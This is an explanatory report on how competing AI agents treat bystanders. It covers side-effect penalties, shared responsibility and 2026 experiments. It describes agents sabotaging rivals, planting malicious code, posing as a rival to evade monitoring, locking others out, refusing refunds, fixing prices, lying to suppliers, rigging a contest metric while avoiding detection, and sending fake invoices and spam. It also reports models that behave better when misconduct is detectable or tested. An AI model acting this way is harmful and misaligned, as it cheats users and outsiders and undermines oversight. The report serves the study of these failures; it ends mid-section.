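The $70,000 expected harm from disabling the devices includes $50,000 for a small risk that one person dies. The $10,000 from the providers' block is all small losses. Adding the two kinds of harm together assumes that enough missed work calls are as bad as a death, which many people reject. Beckers and colleagues suggest an extra penalty whenever a group listed in advance, such as people who depend on medical alarms, suffers much more on average than everyone else. A large enough penalty works almost like a ban on such actions, as long as the agent has an alternative that spares the group.

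### Penalties for side effects

Researchers who work on robots have faced the same question about defaults. They want a robot that carries a box across a room to avoid breaking a vase on the way, without having to list everything it might break. Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward *r* that the agent gets for its task:

$$r - \beta\, d(s;\, s')$$

Here *s* is the state of the world after the agent acts, *s′* is the baseline state, and *d* measures how far *s* is from *s′*. The weight *β* has the same role as *λ*. In the paper's preferred version, *d* is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach other states, so breaking a hundred vases incurs a larger penalty than breaking one. Every baseline the paper describes can create an incentive for some bad behaviour or leave it unpenalised.

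| Baseline | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| The world as it was when the agent started | The agent takes a dish off a restaurant's conveyor belt so that a diner can't eat it |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase from a belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back to be smashed |
| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | A self-driving car on a bend spills coffee without penalty, because doing nothing would have meant a crash |

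The agent interferes with the diner because it counts any irreversible change as damage, and eating is irreversible. A trading agent with this baseline might obstruct other people's trades to keep prices where they were. The agent puts the vase back because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so it counts the vase as a deviation for as long as the vase stays intact.

In small grid worlds, comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems. The agent also has to look ahead, because some harm arrives late. A vase the agent has just put on a belt is still whole, and a disabled router may hurt nobody until its owner needs the medical alarm that evening.

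Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change by its effect on a set of other goals that the agent might have had. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be how well the agent could pursue goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

$$\sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

In one of their test worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects such as pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, so that the agent has no reason to disable its own off switch. When the penalty's weight was above 1, however, the agent never finished its task, much as the shop's agent does nothing when *λ* is above 40.

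These penalties are attractive because nobody has to name the bystanders. But they measure what the agent itself can still do, so an agent could wreck a stranger's router without penalty if that left all of its own options open.

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) uses other people's options instead. The agent estimates how well others will be able to pursue their own goals in the state it leaves behind, multiplies that estimate by a "caring coefficient", and adds the result to its reward. In one grid world, two agents each need the only key to a factory. In the version where both act at once, the agent gets a share of the other's reward as it goes along.

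| Caring coefficient | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| About 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

A selfish agent leaves with the key. Returning it would lower the agent's own reward by 1 and raise the other agent's by 90, so an agent that gives the other's reward a weight of just over 1/90 will return it. An agent with a weight above 1 will let the other go first, which shifts 8 of reward to the other agent and leaves the total unchanged. Designers may therefore be able to prevent a lot of harm with a very small weight when sparing someone lowers an agent's own reward this little.

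Giving one bystander too much weight can hurt another. In a second example, an agent cares strongly about a gardener who hates people crossing her garden. It spends 50 points on a fence, which forces a third agent to take a longer route. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tested a version of the reward that penalizes an agent for making people worse off than at the start but gives no credit for helping them. That version seems closer to what a competitor owes strangers, though it uses the same starting-state baseline that led to the stolen sushi.

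All of these experiments use tiny worlds, and the other agents in *Be Considerate* follow fixed routines. A rival that adapts might learn to exploit an agent's concern for bystanders. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear how the agent would get realistic estimates of what other people want, or how to compare one person's rewards with another's.

### When many agents act at once

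An agent can obey its own limit while many similar agents together do serious damage. Suppose the same devices, spread across 10,000 homes, are attacking 500 companies. Each company's agent sends a short query to every device to check whether it is infected, which slows the device and costs each household one cent. One agent does $100 of harm, far below a limit of $20,000, but all 500 together do $50,000. The worm Welchia overloaded networks in much the same way, with searches that were individually harmless.

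Dividing the limit among the agents would solve this if anyone knew how many there were. With 500 agents, a shared limit of $20,000 would allow each $40 of harm, so none could send all its queries.

Now suppose the queries do no harm unless a device receives more than 100 at once, which crashes it. If all 500 agents send them, every device crashes, and the total harm is again $50,000. Each agent can correctly reason that the devices would crash even if it held back. Its own queries therefore add no harm, and since zero multiplied by any *λ* is still zero, a larger *λ* gives it no more reason to hold back.

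*HANSARD* (2026), a proposed system for investigating what went wrong among AI agents, measures this problem by comparing two amounts: the harm that would have been avoided if the whole group had not acted, and the harm that would have been avoided if single agents had held back one at a time. A value near 1 means that the group did the damage but no member was decisive. Spreading a harmful act over many agents to hide responsibility therefore raises the measure.

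*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assigns each agent a share of responsibility based on what it adds to a group, assuming that everyone outside the group tries to avoid the harm. In the example with 500 agents, a group of 100 causes no crash, but adding one more agent crashes everything. Any of the 500 could be that additional agent, so each bears some responsibility.

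These methods assign responsibility after the crash. To prevent it, each agent would have to count a $100 cost before acting, its equal share of the harm they would all do together. If checking the devices is worth only $60 to its company, it should hold back. The rule works only if most of the agents follow it, because if just one holds back, the other 499 still crash the devices. That is more realistic for software than for people, since one developer can give the same rule to every copy of a model.

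Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, have a central monitor divide the penalty. Their example is a warehouse where robots carry large shelves through a narrow corridor. One robot leaves room for human workers, but several together block the way. If *R* is the joint penalty, *R\** the highest possible one, and $R_i^{\min}$ the lowest that robot *i* could have achieved by changing only its own part, the robot's share of the penalty is proportional to

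$$b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(R^* + R - R_i^{\min}\right)$$

Suppose two large shelves are enough to block the corridor, and *R* and *R\** are both 10. If two robots carry large shelves and a third carries a small one, either of the first two could have cleared the way. Leaving out a tiny constant, those two get a penalty of 4 each and the third gets 2. If all three carry large shelves, none of them could have cleared the way alone, but the formula still gives each a third of the penalty.

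The robots belong to a cooperative system and reduce side effects only as far as their tasks allow. Rival companies have no common monitor and would probably not accept one that saw all their plans. Someone who already sees everyone's traffic could do part of a monitor's job. In the flood, an internet provider could ration the queries that reach each home, as an exchange can pause trading for everyone.

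#### When each leaves it to another

Agents also neglect harm because they expect somebody else to deal with it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build software that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but it could not do both. They compared an agent working alone with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

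The teams' software generally missed more sepsis cases than software built by an agent working alone. The share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Team members were less likely to test the finished system for harm, and when they noticed a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to others. This is partly a side effect of agents learning to stay within their assigned task, which is good behaviour.

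Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review one another's work. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code. Agents in *Worse Together* also did better with a leader when they had to share a limited computing budget, except in the largest teams. These agents were colleagues rather than rivals, so the results may understate how easily competing agents would each leave it to the others to protect bystanders.

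A mathematical result supports putting one party in charge. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, prove that when two agents decide together, they can avoid diffused responsibility only if one of them decides alone. With more than two, the agents have to elect one to decide. The proof doesn't explain the sepsis results, because it defines responsibility by who could have prevented an outcome, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues measured how agents behave. But it does suggest that rules for single agents will leave gaps wherever several agents can affect the same people.

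Rivals are unlikely to elect a leader during a contest, so someone has to assign the decision beforehand. For the flooded shops, the best candidate is each household's internet provider. It knows who its customers are, can phone them, and sees how many companies are asking it to disconnect them. But it has its own business to protect, and may disconnect a customer too readily to avoid trouble with the shops.

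## How do current AI agents treat outsiders when they compete?

In several experiments in 2026, researchers made language-model agents compete, mostly in simulated offices and markets. They usually recorded what the agents did to their rivals, so readers often have to infer the harm to bystanders.

### Rival coding agents

Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model jobs that could not all succeed. Each copy had to move the same Python program to a different programming language, and the program ran on a separate machine that all three could reach. At first, none of them knew about the others. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs with each model.

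Every model soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept finding and shutting down rival programs, and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to label its program as a rival's version so that the rival's monitoring software would leave it alone. This plan was much like that of the hypothetical defence agent that posed as the Red Cross.

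Some conflicts ended by force, when one agent locked the others out. Others ended when all but one agent gave up or all three agreed to a truce. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. In some Mythos runs, the truce came only after one agent had locked the others out and then reversed it. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at cooperating and can use force more quickly.

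In a real company, the bystanders would be the people who rely on the program while three agents keep replacing it. Anthropic recorded how the conflicts ended but did not measure harm to these people. Some agents did consider them. A Mythos Preview agent thought about revoking the others' access, which it called "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against "an infinite deploy war that makes prod unusable" ("prod" is the live version of the program). This lesser-evil argument would be decent if those were the only options, but the agent could also have stopped and asked a person, as agents did in many of the runs that ended in a truce. Those agents typically removed their malicious code, apologised in notes to the others, and explained that their instructions conflicted.

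A truce can harm the people the agents work for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program performed best. The agent working in the language Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents conceded and abandoned their users' instructions without asking the users. For people who relied on the program, this would still have been much better than four hours of sabotage.

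Agents can also crowd out others without any hostility. In another Anthropic experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted. Once other agents are doing this, an agent that asks once a minute will hardly ever get a place, and neither will a person who submits a job by hand. Anthropic did not report on any such person, so the harm to people is inferred too. The company suggests a forum where agents could agree on shared practices, though it says this would depend on the agents' instructions and on how cooperative the model is. Whoever runs the system could also enforce a cap on requests, which would not require the agents to cooperate.

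### Competing vending machines

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests how well AI agents run businesses, includes customers in its simulations. *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent a vending machine business for a simulated year and scores it on its final bank balance. The agent starts with $500 and an instruction to do whatever it takes to maximise that balance. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

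The simulated customers and suppliers are third parties to the competition between the agents. An agent can hurt customers by refusing refunds for faulty items or by agreeing with its rivals to keep prices high. It can hurt suppliers by lying to get a discount.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed under human pseudonyms, knowing that their rivals were AIs but not which ones. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026). Vending Times reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed.

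The broken price agreements that press coverage emphasised are a poor measure of harm to outsiders. A seller that secretly breaks such an agreement helps its customers, though in Sol's case by only one cent. Customers would have been better off if the agents had never agreed on a price floor. An agent does harm outsiders when it breaks a promise to a customer, such as a promise to refund a faulty drink.

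The table lists the models roughly in the order Andon Labs tested them. The published accounts vary in detail, so a blank cell does not mean the model behaved well.

| Model | Refunds | Price agreements | Honesty in deals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.7 | Paid none | Formed cartels | Invented quotes to get discounts |
| GPT-5.5 | Paid all | Joined cartels in one round, refused every offer in a later one | Quoted real prices |
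| Opus 4.8 | | Joined cartels, but less often than earlier Claude models | No deception found |
| Fable 5 | Reasoned that it could skip paying customers | Proposed cartels | Lied to a supplier about a competing offer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | Proposed a price floor | Broke two agreements |
| Opus 5 | Ignored complaints that should have led to refunds | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games | Broke 11 agreements and invented supplier bids |
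| GPT-6 Sol | | None | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Opus 5.5 | Refused refunds | None; considered and rejected collusion about 30 times | Invented past prices |
| Grok 4.7 | Refused most | None | Lied to suppliers and rivals |

Among the models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 differed most clearly in how they treated customers. Each received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. Opus 4.7 paid none and GPT-5.5 paid them all, yet GPT-5.5 made more money in the Arena. Cheating customers was therefore not necessary to win, at least against Opus 4.7.

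Price agreements varied more from round to round. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes an Opus 4.8 agent that agreed to coordinate and then raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent. The same model often threatened rivals with a price war if they did not return to the agreed price. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in five games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. It also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but this explains only part of the difference, because a larger share of its emails were about coordinating.

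Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports the newest Arena results. None of these three models colluded, though Opus 5 had done so in every one of its games. But Opus 5.5 still refused refunds, and Grok 4.7 refused most of them. Customers would have done better than in July unless they received a faulty product, such as a burst can, in which case they would still have lost their money. A model that stops harming customers in one way may continue to harm them in another, so a test for collusion alone would have missed the refused refunds.

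Newer models were not always more honest either. Andon Labs had found that GPT-6 Astra never lied, but GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model it had seen lie to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol also sold stock that it had promised to withdraw. Andon Labs counted a false figure as a lie, rather than a mistake, only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed it had made the number up. By this standard, Opus 5.5 lied when it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda that actually cost it $1.35. It had asked its existing supplier for the $1.00 price but hadn't got it. The new supplier matched the false price. If that supplier would otherwise have matched the real one, the lie cost the supplier 35 cents a can.

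Competition may not be the main cause of this behaviour. The lies that Andon Labs quotes from Opus 5.5 come from runs in which the model had no rivals, so an instruction to maximise money seems to be enough to produce them. Collusion needs a rival, but a shop can refuse refunds without one. Measuring how much competition adds would require comparing the same model's refund rate when it runs alone and when it competes in the Arena.

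Andon Labs observed the unpaid refunds and the lies directly, though they affected only simulated people. How much the cartels cost customers is an inference, because it depends on what the machines would have charged without them.

### What makes an agent touch a rival's work

The rival coding agents used their access to each other's accounts and programs. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) tested when agents use such access. Companies often give an agent broad access that suits its role and then assign it one narrow task. The access stays the same while the tasks change from hour to hour, so the agent can usually reach colleagues' work that it should not touch.

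In Kanchi's first simulation, two agents running on the same model each had to finish a software release by a deadline, using a shared pool of test machines. Either agent could cancel the other's jobs, although its written assignment covered only its own. In some runs Kanchi rewarded each agent for its own result. In others the reward depended on the difference between the two scores:

$$R = 50 + \frac{S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{rival}}}{2}$$

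A finished release scores 100 and a failed one scores 0. An agent that fails while its rival succeeds gets 50 − 50 = 0. If it cancels one of the rival's jobs and the rival fails too, it gets 50 without finishing anything.

Kanchi also varied whether the agent saw a list of possible actions that included interfering with the rival, and whether the prompt stated the effect. Kanchi ran each model 52 times with each combination. The table gives the number of runs in which an agent interfered.

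| Reward depends on | Interference in the list of actions? | GLM-5 | Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes, with its effect | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Difference in scores | Yes | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Difference in scores | Yes, with its effect | 18 | 52 | 48 |

In every run, the agents had a tool for cancelling the rival's jobs, even when their list of options didn't mention it. None of them used it unprompted, even when it would have benefited them. Designers could therefore prevent a lot of interference by leaving other people's systems off the list of options they give an agent, and by not rewarding it for a rival's failure. This may not hold for agents that explore more freely, such as the Claude models that broke into real companies without being given a list of targets.

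Two newer models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 runs across Kanchi's two simulations, including a setting where Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 interfered nine times out of ten. Most settings had only 10 runs, so a model that interferes occasionally could have passed. Opus 5.5 may also have realised that it was being tested. When the two models explained why they held back, they mostly cited harm or fairness, and less often that the work belonged to someone else. Sonnet 5.5 noticed a "tempting shortcut" but wrote that it "would harm the other participant and isn't right".

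Kanchi's second simulation shows that this reason covers more than a rule about ownership does. Two agents worked as security analysts, each with one incident to resolve before a deadline. They shared a single slot for urgent help, which went to the incident with the higher severity rating. Both could finish on time if they took turns sensibly. An agent could delay its rival by lowering the severity rating of the rival's incident or exaggerating that of its own.

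Without any safeguard, Sonnet 4.5 agents interfered with the rival's incident in 27 of 40 runs, and the rival missed its deadline in 15. For DeepSeek, the figures were 24 and 14. Kanchi then tried two defences: a fixed rule that blocked any action on work not assigned to the agent, and a smaller model that judged each action before it took effect. Both stopped all interference. Missed deadlines fell to one for Sonnet 4.5 with the judge model and to none in the other groups.

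The one remaining missed deadline came from an exaggerated rating, which neither defence could catch because the agent had changed only its own record. Similarly, a patient who exaggerates his chest pain makes those behind him wait longer without touching their files. The damage in Kanchi's simulation was small partly because the rival had time to spare. In a small demonstration, the judge also made the opposite error and blocked an action that would have helped the rival.

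Kanchi measured only harm to rivals. Bystanders could suffer in the same way, for example if a third company's incident were waiting for the same slot. Both defences are lists of forbidden acts, and the act that harmed rivals was on neither list. To catch such harm, a company would have to check the agent's ratings against independent evidence, or estimate how an action affects others in the queue.

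### When every user has an agent

People can end up competing simply because their agents need the same thing. *Worse Together* covers four such situations, in which each user makes a reasonable request but not all of the users can get what they want.

In one of them, agents working for 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget overnight. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more valuable work in total than runs of the same scenario without it, so an agent judged only on the total would learn to interfere. A researcher whose job was cancelled would still have a fair complaint, even if the group had gained. Because the researchers are participants in the contest for the budget, the interference counts as harm to rivals.

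The clinic scenarios come closest to measuring harm to bystanders. Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, each with their own agent. To fit one in, an agent has to move a routine patient who already has an appointment and is not part of the contest. A run counts as a success for an urgent patient only if she gets an appointment in time and the displaced patient gets a new one. When the facts about each urgent patient arrived over several calls, teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents succeeded 57 per cent of the time, against 93 per cent for a single agent that handled all the callers. For Opus 5 the figures were 70 and 85 per cent. The score combines both patients' outcomes, so it does not show how often the displaced patient was left without a new appointment.

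Some of these failures came from too much restraint. When Opus 5's agents missed an urgent patient's deadline, they had often booked her for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. This spared the bystander with the routine appointment a small inconvenience, but the urgent patient was not treated in time. The success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from about 71 to 95 per cent when their instructions included giving urgent patients a same-day visit, acting on information from relatives, and booking before the end of the call. Success still required finding another appointment for the displaced patient, so the gain did not come from abandoning bystanders.

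Agents also let people down by not reading their messages in time. In another set of scenarios, personal assistants arranged a shared food order or booking, and one user had a particular request, which sometimes concerned safety, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The agent that placed the order was sent the request in at least 94 per cent of completed runs, but had read it before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73 per cent of failed Opus 5 runs, while simply running them again rescued about 46 per cent. A duty to spare bystanders would not have helped when the agent had not yet read about the medication. The users here were again participants, and a real bystander would usually have no way to message the agent.

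### Does a simulation show real conduct?

The vending machine businesses were simulated, and many of the agents knew it. The instruction to do whatever it takes sounds like the rules of a game, and a person who bluffs at poker may be honest at work. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". If that was its real reason, the result shows how it treats people it believes are fictional. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) likewise cautions that the simulation does not prove Opus 5 would behave the same way in a live business.

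The poker comparison is weakened by the fact that poker players have agreed to be bluffed, while the vending prompt did not state that customers had agreed to be cheated. Even in a game, many people would probably pay the refunds, or at least ask what "whatever it takes" was supposed to include.

The agents' conduct also suggests that they did not treat everything as fictional. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it, although the insurer was no more real than the customers. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily somebody could detect the misconduct. This is a guess based on one model, but if it is right, bystanders are at particular risk, because they often don't know that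 an agent has harmed them.

Opus 4.8's behavior gives the guess some support. When the model declined to collude, it seemed to do so mainly to avoid a penalty, and in one case it wrote that collusion was "probably against the rules". The older Sonnet 4.5 also refused, but wrote that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion". Only Sonnet 4.5's reason would still apply where nobody was checking.

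An agent willing to harm only fictional people still has to know which people are fictional. Mythos 5 got this wrong when it attacked real companies during the hacking tests. Newer Claude models recognised a later exercise as fake, so they may be better at telling the difference.

Simulations can make agents look better as well as worse, because a model may behave better when it picks up signs of a test. Different tests of the same model can also give conflicting results. Five days before reports of Opus 5's broken agreements and cartels, Anthropic described it as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among recent models, according to TechFeed. Both accounts could be true, since a model may be honest with its user but deceive a supplier.

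Some evidence comes from a real-world experiment. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300 and a computer, with instructions to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. After email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, it sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. None of the agents earned anything, and most of them were asleep for most of the time.

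The people who got those invoices and emails were real, so the harm was observed directly. This is evidence that agents mistreat outsiders outside simulations too. But the agents were not clearly competing with each other, and a single 72-hour trial can't show how often a model would do this.

Agents have begun to compete in real markets on a small scale. In Andon Labs' *Make me a Million-Bench*, each AI invents a business and tries to earn more from real customers than the others do. The businesses have had few customers so far. One of them, Same Day Funeral Programs, has made two sales and lost $503. There is therefore little evidence yet of how the agents treat customers.

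## Can restraint be trained into an agent, and what does it cost?

Developers train a language model to predict text, then reward the behaviour they want from it. A model rewarded for winning may learn to do whatever helps it win, including refusing refunds and lying to suppliers, as agents did in the vending simulations. A developer who wants restraint has to reward restraint too, and may lose business to a competitor whose unrestrained agents earn more.

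### What training to win does

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

For each product, a model wrote two pitches. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o mini with different personalities, read both, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to produce the pitch most customers preferred and to predict the customers' comments. They did the same with simulated voters and social media users. They instructed the models to stay truthful. Another model, GPT-4o, compared the finished messages with the source material and flagged misleading ones.

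| Task | Model | Win rate against its untrained version | Misleading messages before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

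One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not say it was. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. El and Zou's most striking figure is a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media, where Qwen's rate rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also increased. Misleading sales pitches harm the buyers, who are bystanders to the agents' contest.

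The sales gains extended from simulated customers to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's 56.2 per cent of the time.

Most of Llama's sales gain probably did not come from deception. In 1,000 contests, the trained model would win about 59 more than an equal rival, but only about three more of its pitches would be misleading. Even if all three won because they misled customers, they would explain little of the gain, unless GPT-4o missed a lot of deception. Qwen's pitches became more misleading and sold hardly any better. A developer who discarded misleading pitches before training would therefore probably lose few sales. Discarding misleading social media posts could sacrifice more wins, because Qwen's 75 extra wins per 1,000 came with about 31 more misleading posts.

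### The training that Anthropic removed

Anthropic has reported a similar side effect in a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.7. In the system card for Opus 4.8, a safety report published with the model, Anthropic says it had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. It found that this training had contributed to dishonesty and other misconduct, and left it out of Opus 4.8.

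Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 in the vending simulations, apart from joining some price cartels, but it earned less. According to Andon Labs, it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". Opus 4.7 also bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

The comparison between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 is the closest thing to a natural experiment on the cost of restraint, but the two models differed in other ways. Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from the highest setting. At the highest setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning, so it had to condense its memory more than twice as often and probably forgot more. Even at the lower setting, it earned less than Opus 4.7.

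Many of Opus 4.8's losses had nothing to do with restraint. An honest operator can refuse to pay a swindler, bargain hard and keep the machine full. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty, and having decided on "premium positioning", it refused to lower the price of a Coke that nobody was buying. Anthropic seems to have taken away useful skills along with the dishonesty when it removed the training.

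Later models, including Fable 5 and Opus 5, also misbehaved. Less than two weeks after its report on Opus 4.8, Andon Labs described how Fable 5 had planned to make a rival depend on it for stock so that it could control the rival's prices. Anthropic had said that it was working on new training to improve business skills while keeping the model ethical, but it is unclear whether Fable 5 or Opus 5 received any of that training.

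The removal is good evidence that one kind of training can make an agent less honest, since Anthropic traced the problem to that training before removing it. Leaving this training out may not be enough, because other training that rewards results may teach the same habits. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* raises the question of which other skills make an agent less honest when it learns them.

### How to train restraint

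Suppose a customer asks a vending agent for $2 back because her can had burst, and the developer wants the agent to pay.

#### Written principles

A developer can start with a principle such as "don't cheat people on your principal's behalf". In constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model drafts a reply, criticises the draft against the principle and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten replies. A model then compares pairs of new replies and picks the one that fits the principle better, and these choices supply the reward for another round of training.

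OpenAI has described a related method called deliberative alignment. The method trains the model on examples of reasoning that apply the written rules, until the model can recall and apply them without having them in its prompt. A grader with access to the rules then scores the model's answers during further training.

Principles can cover situations that nobody planned for, but only if the agent recognises that they apply. For example, an agent may agree that cheating is wrong and still treat an unanswered refund request as a low-priority email rather than as a case of cheating.

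#### Rewards that subtract losses

The developer can also have the agent run a simulated shop many times and subtract customers' losses from its reward. Refusing the refund gains the shop $2 and costs the customer $2. If the developer deducts 1.5 times the customer's loss, refusing scores 2 − 3 = −1, and the agent learns to pay the refund.

This works only if the simulator notices the refusal. If it detects 40 per cent of refusals, the average deduction is $1.20, and refusing is still worth 80 cents to the agent. Because the shop gains exactly what the customer loses, a deduction of *λ* times her loss, detected with probability *q*, makes refusal unprofitable only if

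$$\lambda q > 1$$

With *q* at 0.4, *λ* has to be above 2.5. If *q* is zero, no value of *λ* is high enough, so the agent may learn to replace harms the simulator counts with harms it misses.

#### Practice contests

A practice contest adds rivals to this training. The developer needs to simulate customers and passers-by, record their losses in the scoring, and include some rivals that cheat. The cheats should sometimes be ahead, because an agent that has met only honest rivals has had no practice in holding back when it is losing. The bystanders should also vary, because an agent that has practised only with people who buy soft drinks may not recognise that a patient whose clinic shares its server is a bystander too.

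#### Demonstrations

The developer can instead show the agent what a well-behaved agent does. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, did this with a large "teacher" model, which followed a carefully written prompt, and a small "student", which was to learn the same behaviour without needing the prompt. The student held conversations of its own. At each step, Li and Shi recorded the teacher's 20 most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and trained the student to reduce

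$$\sum_{k=1}^{20} p_T(k)\,\log\frac{p_T(k)}{p_S(k)}$$

where $p_T(k)$ and $p_S(k)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token *k*. The sum is zero when they agree. Since the student writes the conversation, it learns what to do after its own mistakes, which a collection of perfect conversations would not teach it. It can also copy the teacher's faults. Li and Shi's open teacher revealed secrets more often than Claude Sonnet did, and the student was tolerant of leaks too.

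### What developers' documents say about outsiders

The main developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and these differ in how they treat people other than the user.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude states the norm most explicitly. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should not harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests, much as an honest human negotiator would. This clearly forbids inventing a supplier's bid, which Opus 5 did repeatedly. Anthropic says the constitution has a crucial role in training, so Opus 5's conduct shows that training can fail to instill a principle even when it is clearly written down.

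The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models to stay within the scope the user has agreed to and to limit side effects, especially irreversible ones. This would protect many bystanders. But the main honesty rule forbids misleading the user, which does less to protect a supplier negotiating with the user's agent.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026 but has not yet used it in training. According to THE Journal, the code ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. This requirement would have helped in the hacking tests, where agents with impossible tasks attacked outside companies, but it protects outsiders only as far as the code's other rules do.

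General wording like this still relies on the model to notice, for example, that a price floor harms customers who are not in the conversation.

### What reduced harm in tests

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) tested penalties and instructions on agents that shared a code repository. Each agent had its own files, and one agent, Alice, needed a change to a file that belonged to the other, Bob. A reviewer was supposed to approve such changes but had stopped responding. Bob could help Alice by editing his file, but this sometimes broke the software of an absent team, the bystander. Every task with this risk also had a harmless way to help.

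In one test, both agents lost 10 points for each of the absent team's checks that failed, and they saw a running record of these losses. In two other tests, they got a report on the damage after each task but lost no points. Each row of the table covers 200 tasks. The fourth column is the product of the second and third.

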